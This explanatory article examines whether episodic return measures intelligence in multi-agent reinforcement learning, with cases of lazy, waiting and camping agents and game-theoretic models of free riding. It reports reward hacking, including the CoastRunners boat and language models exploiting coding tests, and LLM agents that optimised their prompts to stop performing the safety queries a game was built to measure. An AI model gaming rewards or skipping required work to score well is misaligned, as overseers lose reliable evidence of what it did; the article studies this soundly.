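# Does episodic return measure an agent's intelligence? High scores from waiting and other trivial strategies in multi-agent environments

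## What is episodic return, and why is it taken as a sign of intelligence?

Episodic return is the total reward that an agent collects in one run of a task. It is the usual score in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. To find out which of two programs is better, researchers normally run both and compare their average returns. Return is easy to compute, and the same method works for a maze, a card game or a fleet of simulated warehouse robots. But an agent can also collect a lot of reward without much skill, particularly when other agents share its environment, so a high return does not always indicate ability.

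The agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a program that steers a robot. At each time step it receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the situation, and chooses an action. The environment (everything outside the agent) then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as a game of chess up to checkmate. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes these tasks from continual ones, which have no natural end and for which researchers use the average reward per step instead of episodic return.

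The return adds up the rewards of the episode, usually with a discount for later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum. With γ = 0.99, as in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so reaching the reward sooner gives a slightly higher return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The environment and the policy can both be random, so G can differ from one episode to the next. Theorists therefore work with its expected value, V(π) = E[G], the average over all the episodes that policy π could produce. Experimenters can't observe V(π) directly, so they estimate it by averaging the returns from the episodes they run.

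Even in a single-agent environment, agents' ranking by return can depend on the episode's length. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and sticks to it, and another that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. If the episode continues and neither agent changes its policy, the second catches up at about step 640 and then stays ahead.

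### What changes when agents share an environment

Put several agents in the environment and each one's reward depends on what all of them do. The expected return of agent i becomes a function of the whole set of policies,

Uᵢ(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ ]

and there is no longer any such thing as the return of policy πᵢ on its own. With one set of partners a policy may earn a great deal, and with another set the very same policy may earn nothing.

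In level-based foraging, a small grid world that researchers often use, a robot's return depends heavily on how the designer assigns reward. Robots and food items each have a level, and robots standing next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's. The designer may give individual rewards, which go only to the robots that took part in a collection, or a team reward, which gives every robot +1 whenever any robot collects an item. Competitive games such as chess have zero-sum rewards, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

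Every member of a team receives the same team reward, so it doesn't show which robot collected the items and which stood still. A zero-sum return depends on the opponent's skill, so a mediocre chess player can win 90% of games against beginners. Individual rewards seem the most reliable of the three, but they can also depend on other agents. A level-1 robot that always has a level-3 neighbour will collect items it could never collect alone.

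### The best case for return

The argument for treating episodic return as a sign of intelligence starts from the idea that an agent's intelligence shows in what it achieves, and that reward defines achievement with the fewest assumptions about the agent. A tester cannot explain a task to a rat, or assume that a machine understands English, but can reward either of them for doing the task.

Legg and Hutter built the most ambitious definition of intelligence on this footing. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, universal intelligence, is

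Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in a set E

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected return in environment μ, and stands for the "ability to achieve". Legg and Hutter drop the discount factor and admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, which keeps the return finite without a free parameter. The set E, the "wide range", contains every environment that meets this condition and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. Each additional bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much. Some uneven weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting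 to express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

The definition ranks some easy cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, has a very high return in chess and a poor one in every other environment, so its Υ is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations, because that agent learns simple regularities in almost every environment. So even under the theory most favourable to return, a very high return in one environment counts for almost nothing.

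The definition also has well-known problems. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer, which is why Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the measure "entirely subjective", even though Hutter co-proposed it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in the few environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify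 the weights.

These objections are mostly to the weights. They don't refute the idea that good returns across very many different environments are hard to get by accident or with a simple trick. A result from an early attempt at a practical test is more worrying. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reports that humans usually scored about as well as relatively simple programs on a prototype. One explanation it offers is that the prototype hardly tested social intelligence, which is a reason to extend such measures to several agents.

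Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a bolder claim in "Reward is enough" (2021). Legg and Hutter add up an agent's performance across many environments, whereas they consider a single environment that is rich enough. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. They give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To keep a real kitchen clean, it must tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, remember where they are, predict mess from conversation and persuade small children to make less of it. The robot acquires perception and language without separate rewards for them, because it needs both to keep the kitchen clean. TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) quotes their parallel with animals, whose experience is so varied that staying fed or reproducing may require them to forage, fight and flee. If this is right, high return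 in such an environment is excellent evidence of intelligence, since an agent without these abilities could not earn it.

The paper drew several replies. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept the hypothesis for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but deny that a single number can represent several conflicting objectives. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety, and someone needs at least 4 on both. Only the third policy meets that need, but if the return is a weighted average of the two scores, one of the other policies will always have the highest return, at least 5, whatever the weights. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, later listed the underlying assumption, that maximising a reward signal can capture every goal, among the field's dogmas.

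In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. A designer can forbid this in the reward function, but Glukhov points out that a human has then supplied part of the intelligence. This is a stronger objection to return as a measure than the one about conflicting objectives, because it undermines the inference from high return to ability. The robot needs social intelligence only if no simpler policy earns as much, and whether one does depends on the particular kitchen and reward.

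Both arguments also concern settings very different from the usual benchmark. Legg and Hutter sum over infinitely many environments, and Silver and his co-authors assume a very rich one, whereas a benchmark score usually comes from one game or a handful. In Υ, an environment where every policy earns the maximum adds the same amount to every agent's score, so the agents' ranking depends only on the other environments. If that environment is the whole benchmark, all agents get the same score and the benchmark can't rank them.

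### Three ways a high return can mislead

Sometimes the reward doesn't match the intended goal. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company used the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) treats this as a case of reward shaping, in which rewards for intermediate steps changed which policy was optimal. The boat timed its movements well but was not good at racing.

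Researchers now study the same problem in language models, where it is called reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. The GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in experiments with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples.

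In other cases the reward is right, but the agent gets it through others' work or luck. Under a team reward, an agent that waits while its partners collect the food gets the same return as they do. To illustrate luck, Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so by the 13th round any sensible player says "Yes", and the questioner then shoots them. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. A tester who saw only this episode would rank that player higher, even though the sensible player had the better policy.

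Other tasks do not require the ability being tested. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the reward is always maximal, so doing nothing is as good as anything else. In their subtler coin game, a player guesses each round how many heads two coins will show, and wins $1 if right. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. A player who tracks the results and is ready to adapt can expect to win no more. Adapting helps only if each coin favours one side more than two-thirds of the time. Always saying "one" is a trivial policy for a test of learning because it lacks the ability the tester wants to measure. Rewriting the reward would fix the boat race, but the coin game needs different coins.

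### When a score is evidence of an ability

In each of these cases, an agent without the ability still scores high. So a score is evidence of an ability to the extent that agents without that ability score low.

Suppose that 90% of skilled agents and 60% of unskilled agents reach a benchmark's pass mark. In a group of 100 skilled and 100 unskilled agents, 90 skilled and 60 unskilled ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that an agent is skilled from 50% to only 60% (90/150). If just 5% of unskilled agents passed, a pass would raise it to about 95%. In general, a pass multiplies the odds of skill by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 1.5 in the first case and 18 in the second. In the first case, a failure is more informative than a pass, because 10 skilled and 40 unskilled agents fail, which lowers the probability of skill to 20%. If only one agent in ten were skilled to begin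 with, a pass at the original rates would raise the probability to only about 14%.

The ratio can even fall below 1. OpenAI reported that the circling boat scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally, so a score that high was evidence against the ability to race.

To apply the criterion, a tester has to run agents that lack the ability and record their scores. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues want test environments to be balanced, meaning that a random agent averages 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. This sets a baseline for one trivial policy. An agent that stands still or repeats a fixed sequence of actions may do far better than a random one, especially alongside capable partners. To find out, the tester has to run it in the same role and with the same partners as the agent under test.

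## How does an agent that waits for others earn a high return?

An agent can earn a high return by waiting whenever it benefits from work that others do. In a simple game, two agents, A and B, must get through a corridor blocked by rubble. Each agent either clears the rubble or waits, and both walk through once the corridor is open. Each receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. Clearing the rubble carries a total penalty of 0.5, which an agent takes in full if it clears alone and splits with the other if both clear.

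| Returns (A, B) | B clears | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A clears | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The highest return in this game is 1, and only a waiter can get it. If a tester ranked the agents by return after one episode with one clearer and one waiter, the waiter would come first despite having done nothing. It would get the same return even if it were unable to clear rubble.

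The team's average return doesn't show whether any agents waited, because it is 0.75 whether the two agents share the work or one does all of it. The average is even less informative in a larger group, where more agents can wait without lowering it. Clearing the rubble reduces the total return of n agents by 0.5, so their average is 1 − 0.5/n however they divide the work. Ten agents average 0.95 whether all ten clear rubble or nine of them wait.

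Testing each agent with many partners gives a clearer a higher average than a waiter only if more than a third of those partners wait. If a fraction p of the partners clear, a waiter averages p and a clearer averages 0.75p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.25p. The two averages are equal at p = 2/3. When 90% of partners clear, the waiter averages 0.9 and the clearer 0.725, but when only half clear, the waiter averages 0.5 and the clearer 0.625.

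### Team reward and the lazy agent

Suppose the designer of the corridor game gives both agents the team's average reward. Waiting no longer earns more than clearing, but as long as A clears, B gets 0.75 whatever it does. A learning algorithm strengthens the actions that raise an agent's reward, and clearing doesn't raise B's. If B never learns to clear, it becomes what researchers call a lazy agent, a team member that contributes little because its partners already earn the team reward.

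A partner's early success can also discourage an agent from learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) summarises an explanation from Sunehag et al.'s 2017 paper on value decomposition, a method that splits a team's estimated return into a part for each agent. Both agents start out acting more or less at random. Agent A happens to find a useful policy, and the team begins to earn reward. Agent B is still exploring, and many of the actions it tries get in A's way. The team reward then drops, and the algorithm makes B's recent actions less likely. Standing still never causes such a drop, so B gradually learns to stand still.

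Suppose A alone earns 10 points per episode, a clumsy B reduces that to 8, and a practised B would raise it to 16. B may keep waiting because the pair's return has to fall to 8 before it can reach 16, and an algorithm that only follows improvements will stop at 10.

Kapoor links the problem to partial observability. An agent that sees only its own surroundings often can't tell whether it or a partner earned a reward. More agents make the signal worse. Kapoor gives the example of a simple game from a 2017 paper by Lowe and colleagues, in which each agent has two actions. Each added agent halves the chance that a single sample moves the policies in the right direction.

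Finding a lazy team member requires a record of what each agent does. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) recorded this in a simulated warehouse in *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments*. Four robots have 300 steps to carry boxes from a queue to a dropping station on a 10-by-15 grid, and each box takes two robots to carry. Each delivery gives every robot +5, whoever carried the box. Lifting a box gives +2, and if a box is dropped at a decoy station, each robot loses 5. A robot observes its own position, whether it is carrying a box, and the 5-by-5 area around it. The robots learn through independent Q-learning, in which each robot estimates the future reward of its actions from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

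The trained team earned a middling reward. A plot of one successful episode shows how far each robot travelled and how many boxes it delivered. Some robots moved much less than the others, and robot 4 carried almost nothing, although it received the same +5 as the carriers for every delivery. The box count complements the distance measure because, judged by distance alone, a robot that merely wandered about would seem to contribute.

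Pina and colleagues then changed the reward each robot learned from. Each robot multiplied a positive team reward by 1 if it was carrying a box at that moment or had been just before, and by 0 if not. A robot that stood aside while others delivered a box now learned from a reward of zero. After this training, all four robots carried roughly the same number of boxes, and the team's reward was much higher over six independent runs. The box counts are weaker evidence than the team rewards because they come from one episode for each method. The fix also needs a designer who already knows what helping looks like in this task.

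One idle robot lowered the team's reward in the warehouse because the other three could form only one pair of carriers, which halved the team's carrying capacity. But a tester who saw only the middling reward could not have known that one robot was idle, since four clumsy robots that all worked hard could have earned the same amount.

### A passive agent dragged to its goal

Individual rewards don't fully solve the problem, because a partner may bring a passive agent to its goal by accident. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde et al., 2019) reports this in a task called COMPROMISE. A spring ties two agents together. Each has its own landmark and earns a reward of 10 for reaching it, after which the landmark moves to a random place. The agents do well if they take turns, for instance by both heading for whichever landmark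 is closer. But if one agent never tries to reach its landmark, the other does best by dragging its passive partner along while collecting its own rewards.

This happened when the researchers trained the agents with TeamReg, a method that pushes each agent to act in ways its partner can predict. One agent became dominant and the other docile. Occasionally, the dominant agent dragged the docile one across the docile one's landmark by chance, which earned the docile agent a reward of 10. The docile agent therefore had a positive return without attempting the task. Unlike the waiter in the corridor, it had a lower return than its partner, which gained the most from the docile agent's passivity.

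The docile agent eventually learned from these accidental rewards what its landmark was for, and it started to pull in its own direction. The dominant agent had never learned to compromise, so its return collapsed, and the average over both agents fell too. Anyone who followed only the average would have seen a team getting worse, even though one agent had just learned the task.

TeamReg agents averaged 8.8 on COMPROMISE at the end of training. The standard algorithm that TeamReg extends averaged 18.1, and CoachReg, which trains agents to switch between behaviours at the same moment, averaged 31.1. Dragging doesn't seem common, though. Roy and colleagues checked 150 training runs for each of several algorithms and found large gaps between the two agents only in TeamReg runs that gave predictability a high weight.

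### Work that benefits everyone

The open corridor is a small example of a public good, the economists' term for something that benefits everyone, including those who didn't help provide it. The agents have to provide it only once, but in Clean Up, a grid game that later became a contest task, they have to keep providing the public good. Agents get a reward of +1 for every apple they pick in an orchard. Waste builds up in a nearby river, and the more there is, the more slowly the apples grow, until they stop growing altogether. Agents can clean the river, but they get no reward for cleaning and can't pick apples while they're there.

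If one of five agents cleans for the whole episode while the other four pick 100 apples each, the cleaner's return is 0 and the others get 100 each. An agent that did nothing would also get 0, even though the cleaner kept the orchard alive.

In the corridor, an agent that was sure its partner would wait would do better to clear, since it would gain 1 and lose 0.5. Waiting is attractive only because the partner might clear. In Clean Up, by contrast, an agent may lose by cleaning even if nobody else cleans, because the others eat most of the apples that its work produces. Holmström described this situation in 1982 in his model of moral hazard in teams. Extra effort benefits the team if it adds more to the team's output than it costs. But if an agent receives only a share α of the output, the effort benefits that agent only if α times the added output exceeds the cost. A self-interested member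 therefore won't make an effort that meets the first condition but not the second, even though the team would gain from it.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns the model into a text game. Each agent sees the values of several options and must choose one. One of the options is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. To find out, that agent has to pay for a query and give up an easy question of its own worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if every agent picks its best safe option.

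To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner in a two-agent version so that the team succeeded if and only if the tested model made the query. Success gave the pair a reward of 1.0, of which the model received a share α. Making the query reduced the model's return by k plus the 0.35 it would have received from the question it gave up, so the model gained only if α was greater than 0.35 + k. With k = 0.10 and α = 0.40, the query lowers the model's return by 0.05 (0.40 − 0.45) but raises the pair's total by 0.55 (1.0 − 0.45).

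Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each model, and some models followed this threshold almost exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never queried just below it and always queried just above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra queried in 0 of 405 decisions just below the threshold and in 404 of 405 just above. Other models often queried to benefit the team even though it lowered their own payoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did so in 46.3% and 97.9%, respectively, of the decisions where a query would lose them money.

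The models that held back understood the game. All five models in this comparison could identify the better-paying action at least 99.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol contributed nothing below the threshold because it accurately pursued the payoff Malenfant had assigned to it. An agent's contribution to a public good can therefore also be a poor sign of its ability.

### Camping in a game for the last survivor

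In the corridor and the orchard, an agent that waits needs another agent to do useful work. In a game that the last survivor wins, it can win just because the others make mistakes.

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge et al., 2018) introduced such a game as a research benchmark, modelled on the console game Bomberman. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board full of walls, some of them wooden. At each step an agent moves in one of four directions, stays still, or lays a bomb. Ten steps later the bomb explodes, destroying wooden walls and killing any agent within reach, including the one that laid it. In the team version, two agents play against two others, and a team wins when both opponents are dead. In the 2018 team competition, agents received a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A game still undecided after 800 steps was a draw.

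An untrained agent's bombs are mostly a danger to itself. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) calculates how likely an agent is to die from its own bomb if it moves at random after laying it. The probability is between 38% and 46% on a typical starting board, depending on the corner, and 16% in the middle of an empty board. An agent may need about eight bombs just to reach its opponents. If each has a 40% chance of killing it, the chance of surviving all eight is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, and the agent still won't have earned anything by then. It therefore learns that bombs tend to precede a loss. Resnick and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum: the agent avoids blowing itself up by never using bombs, and small changes to this policy don't improve it.

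Many opponents are careless, and when they blow themselves up, an agent that has stayed safe and waited gets the +1. It could never beat careful opponents. RBC Borealis, a research lab whose team entered the 2018 competition, calls such a win a false positive and warns that it can reward passive policies like camping (staying in a safe place and waiting). Conversely, an agent that is playing sensibly but misjudges one of its own bombs gets −1 and learns to avoid whatever it was doing.

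Team play adds the lazy-agent problem. If one agent kills both opponents while its partner waits somewhere safe, both get +1. An agent that blew itself up early also gets +1 if its partner wins, so the learning algorithm reinforces the moves that led it to kill itself.

An agent can succeed because its opponents kill themselves. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal et al., 2019) reports only that this happens "quite often", but one of its comparisons gives a rough idea of how much success comes this way. SimpleAgent, the scripted player that comes with Pommerman, lays bombs when it is near an opponent and sometimes dies from them. CautiousAgent is a modified SimpleAgent that lays a bomb only when a kill is certain. The paper's trained agent, also called Skynet, won about 70% of its games against a team of SimpleAgents but only about 10% against a team of CautiousAgents, counting draws as games not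 won. The two teams differed mainly in when they laid bombs, so a good part of the 70% probably depended on SimpleAgent's recklessness. That can't explain the whole drop, because the cautious team also killed some of its challengers.

Skynet had similar trouble with opponents that moved at random, avoided danger and never laid a bomb. When it trained against them, its win rate never reached 20%, and almost all the other games were draws. These opponents posed no threat, but they also couldn't lose by accident, so Skynet had to corner and kill them to win.

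Some learned agents went beyond waiting and provoked the suicides. RBC Borealis describes one that beat SimpleAgent without laying any bombs. When SimpleAgent laid a bomb and tried to step away to a neighbouring cell, the learned agent stepped towards the same cell. The rules send both agents back when they collide like this, so the learned agent repeated the move until the bomb went off under SimpleAgent. The trick takes good timing, but it works only against SimpleAgent. Agents that had learned it stopped laying bombs and became easy targets for others.

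The lab also entered a cautious team in the competition to test a suspicion that SimpleAgent would become strong if it stopped laying bombs. RBC Borealis describes a player that lays no bombs, while the Skynet paper describes one that lays them only when a kill is certain. The team finished seventh of 25 participants, but the top three teams all used tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves.

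Gao and colleagues tried to remove the incentives to camp. In one experiment, they gave agents a reward of 0.001 for stepping onto a cell that wasn't among the last 30 they had visited. For Skynet, they cut the reward of a dead agent on a winning team to 0.5. This creates a new error, because an agent that kills one opponent and dies fighting the other now earns less than a partner that hid and survived. Training against opponents that never lay bombs is a cleaner remedy, since it rules out wins that come from opponents blowing themselves up.

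### Loafing in teams of language models

All these agents learned by trial and error in small simulated worlds. In 2026 several groups looked for similar behaviour in teams of language models. They called it "social loafing", a psychology term for people making less effort as their group grows. The experiments measure quite different things under this name, and most don't involve an agent that free-rides on its partners' work.

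*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after early experiments on the output of human groups, compares how output per member falls with group size among people and among language models that debate a question. It uses the formula R = 1/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the group size, R is the fraction of its potential that each member adds, and ρ is how strongly the members' answers are correlated. ρ was between 0.02 and 0.35 for human groups and between 0.56 and 0.85 for the models. By this formula, ten debating models are worth about 1.2 to 1.7 independent ones, compared with 2.4 to 8.5 for ten people.

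The cause is redundancy. Each model may work through the whole problem and still add almost nothing, because the others reach the same answer or make the same mistake. The paper calls the resemblance to human groups a structural analogy and doesn't claim that the models loaf. But a tester faces much the same difficulty as with a lazy agent. If ten models solve a problem that one could have solved, the team's score doesn't show that the other nine were unnecessary.

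Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, use the term "cognitive loafing", but their models had no real partners. They gave a model a reasoning puzzle and told it that other named models would check its answer. When Shehata and Li named two or more, they also said that these models had already agreed on an answer, which was wrong. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.23 on puzzles set among software bug reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 0.59 in its worst condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the false answer.

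If the models had been leaving the work to others, just mentioning a checker should have lowered their accuracy. In eight of nine combinations of model and background text, mentioning a single checker with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 0.04. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.25 on puzzles set among chat conversations. GPT-5.4's reasoning also often contained the evidence for the correct answer before the model gave the false one, which looks more like giving in to a majority than saving effort. There was no team score to hide the failure, so it showed directly in the model's own accuracy.

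*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested a live team with a common score. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini had 180 seconds to serve as many soups as possible in a simulated kitchen based on the cooking game Overcooked. In some episodes, the researchers secretly instructed one cook to misbehave about 30% of the time. One version of this cook promised in the chat to do a job and then did something else. Another did useful work but took over its teammates' jobs, and a third put ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, so the others had to walk further.

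The team made fairly close to the normal number of soups with the cook that broke its promises, and usually also with the one that took over others' jobs. The number fell most with the cook that misplaced ingredients. So the team's score partly concealed an unreliable member, in part because its teammates covered for it. In 48.3% of their messages correcting the promise-breaker, they changed their own plans instead of telling it what to do. The chat was a much more reliable way to identify the unreliable cook than the score. Teammates named the promise-breaker in 90% of episodes, and the other two in 88% and 97%.

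Heo and colleagues deliberately introduced the loafing, and the culprit still worked properly most of the time, so this doesn't show that language models loaf on their own. When the researchers asked the cooks to identify whoever was causing a breakdown, teams with no misbehaving member served 37.5% fewer soups.

In Malenfant's text game, the models chose how much effort to make. When they played the full game without scripted partners, the missing work usually showed in the team's results. As the penalty for each query, k, rose from 0 to 0.40, Claude Opus 4.8's query rate fell from 100% to 13.3%, and team success fell from 93.3% to zero. Not all of this was loafing, because a fully cooperative pair should also stop querying once k exceeds 0.30. Two agents that both query score 0.65 − k each, while two that both answer their own questions score 0.35 each.

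Malenfant then let the models improve their own instructions with an optimisation method called GEPA. Each model reviewed records of its past games and their scores, and rewrote its prompt to score higher. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%. The share of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%, so the agents had practically stopped doing the work that the game was designed to measure.

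They could do this because the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The optimised prompt relied on this pattern, which was apparent only across many games, so neither agent needed a warning from the other. This wasn't strictly free riding, because neither agent had a diligent partner to exploit. When Malenfant kept the prompt fixed and removed the link between an option's value and its safety, team success fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

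## Is waiting sometimes the intelligent choice?

There is a good case that the waiter in the corridor acts intelligently. Its task was to maximise its return, and no policy gets a higher return than waiting when its partner clears the rubble. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as Legg and Hutter define it, the waiter has achieved its goal completely and without effort. Critics who call its policy degenerate are judging it by a goal that the reward doesn't include, perhaps that agents should do their share of the work. The same argument applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which stopped making queries in Malenfant's game exactly when a query would have lowered its payoff.

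This defence is partly right. Waiting isn't a mistake when it maximises return, and a designer who wants agents to share the work should change the reward. A trivial policy, meaning one that lacks the ability being tested, isn't necessarily a mistake either. But the defence assumes that waiting does maximise return, which depends on which other agents are in the corridor.

### The equilibrium of the corridor game

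In the corridor, waiting is the best reply to an agent that clears (it earns 1 instead of 0.75) and the worst reply to one that waits (0 instead of 0.5).

Game theorists call this the snowdrift game. *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2008) describes two drivers whose road is blocked by snow, each of whom can shovel or sit in the car. If one driver won't shovel, the other does better to shovel alone than to stay stuck. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate is the better choice whatever the other player does.

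A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The corridor game has three. In two of them, one agent clears and the other waits. In the third, each agent clears with probability p and otherwise waits. An agent will only randomise if both actions earn the same on average, since otherwise it would always take the better one. This happens at p = 2/3, where each action earns an average of 2/3.

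With partners that clear two-thirds of the time, an agent that always clears, one that always waits and one that chooses at random all average 2/3. A tester could not tell the three apart by their average return, even after a million episodes with these partners.

Selection by return pushes populations towards the equilibrium. Zheng and colleagues simulated agents that compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and sometimes copy that agent if it earned more. Clearing earns a higher return and spreads while clearers are scarce, but waiting does so once clearers make up more than two-thirds of the population. Selecting agents by return thus tends to remove the difference in return between those that work and those that don't.

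The random equilibrium is also a poor result for the agents. In one episode out of nine, neither agent clears and both get 0. Two naive agents that always clear, without considering whether to wait, earn 0.75 each, which is more than each agent earns in the equilibrium.

### Waiting in larger groups

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) presents the best-known model of waiting in a group. Each of N players gains b if at least one of them acts, and each player who acts loses c, which is less than b. As in the corridor, the best action depends on what the others do.

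Suppose each player abstains with probability q. A player who acts is certain to get b − c. A player who abstains gets b unless all N − 1 others abstain too, so its expected payoff is b(1 − q^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

When the cost is one-fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2), two players each abstain with probability 0.20, and five players each abstain with probability 0.2^(1/4), or about 0.67. The probability that nobody acts, q^N, rises from 4% to about 13%. But the expected payoff is b − c, or 0.8b, in both groups, so it does not reflect that members of the larger group are idle more than three times as often.

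A player can also guarantee itself b − c by always acting. Diekmann points out that the equilibrium, in which players sometimes abstain, yields no more than this on average, which weakens the defence of waiting. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, note that some theorists, including Harsanyi, have concluded that the players should simply volunteer. But if everyone else follows this advice, a player does better by abstaining, which yields b.

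Weesie and Franzen analyse the case where volunteers split the cost, as they do in the corridor. The equilibrium return is then higher than an agent can guarantee itself (2/3 against 0.5 in the two-agent corridor), so waiting does bring a gain. Splitting the cost also makes return an even worse guide to effort. Solving Zheng and colleagues' equation with the corridor's costs shows that each agent clears with a probability of about 26% when there are five agents, down from 67% when there are two. The corridor stays blocked in 22% of episodes instead of 11%, but the average return rises slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70, because each agent bears much less of the cost of clearing.

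People only partly behave like this. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that each person volunteers less in larger groups, but they typically don't find that larger groups go without a volunteer more often. Weesie and Franzen used a questionnaire to present the game to students in Berne. The exact probabilities fitted the answers poorly, although students did volunteer more when they could share the cost. Even in theory, larger groups needn't do worse. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost falls exponentially with the number of volunteers, and if it starts low enough, a larger group may be more likely to produce the good.

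### When weakness pays

So far the agents have had equal abilities. When their abilities differ, the less able agent may earn more *because* it is less able, which is a harder problem for return as a measure of intelligence than a tie.

In *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, Seeman (2013) gives the example of two students with a joint assignment of ten questions. Each question requires the answer to the previous one, and the students can't exchange work before the deadline. Both get a point for every question that either of them solves. Solving a question takes the stronger student 0.1 points' worth of effort. The weaker student needs the same effort for each of the first seven questions, but 1.1 points' worth for each of the last three, which is more than the point each one earns.

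The weaker student will therefore never go beyond question seven. The stronger student would rather solve all ten alone, scoring 10 − 1 = 9, than do nothing and score 7. In the only equilibrium, the stronger student solves everything, while the weaker student does nothing and scores 10. If the weaker student became as capable as the other, there would be a second equilibrium in which the roles are reversed and the improved student scores 9. The old equilibrium would still exist, so improving might not lower the student's score, but it couldn't raise it. A score of 10 in this game suggests, if anything, that the student is the weaker one.

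Seeman's explanation is that inability works as a credible threat. A student who announces "I won't do the last three" could be bluffing if capable of doing them, but not if unable to. *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (2011) reports a related result, that people waiting for someone to volunteer may prefer not to find out how burdensome volunteering would be for them.

Seeman proves that the effect cannot occur in two-player games with a constant total payoff, such as chess, where improving one player's payoffs never lowers what that player gets in equilibrium. It can occur only when players share an interest in getting something done, as teammates do.

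Some able players also have a reason to look weak. In another of Seeman's examples, a school uses a ten-question test to pick students for an honours class that takes hard work to pass. Moderate students could earn a place, but they prefer the easy class and stop after six questions, just as slow students do. Both types get a utility of 106, and the test can't separate them.

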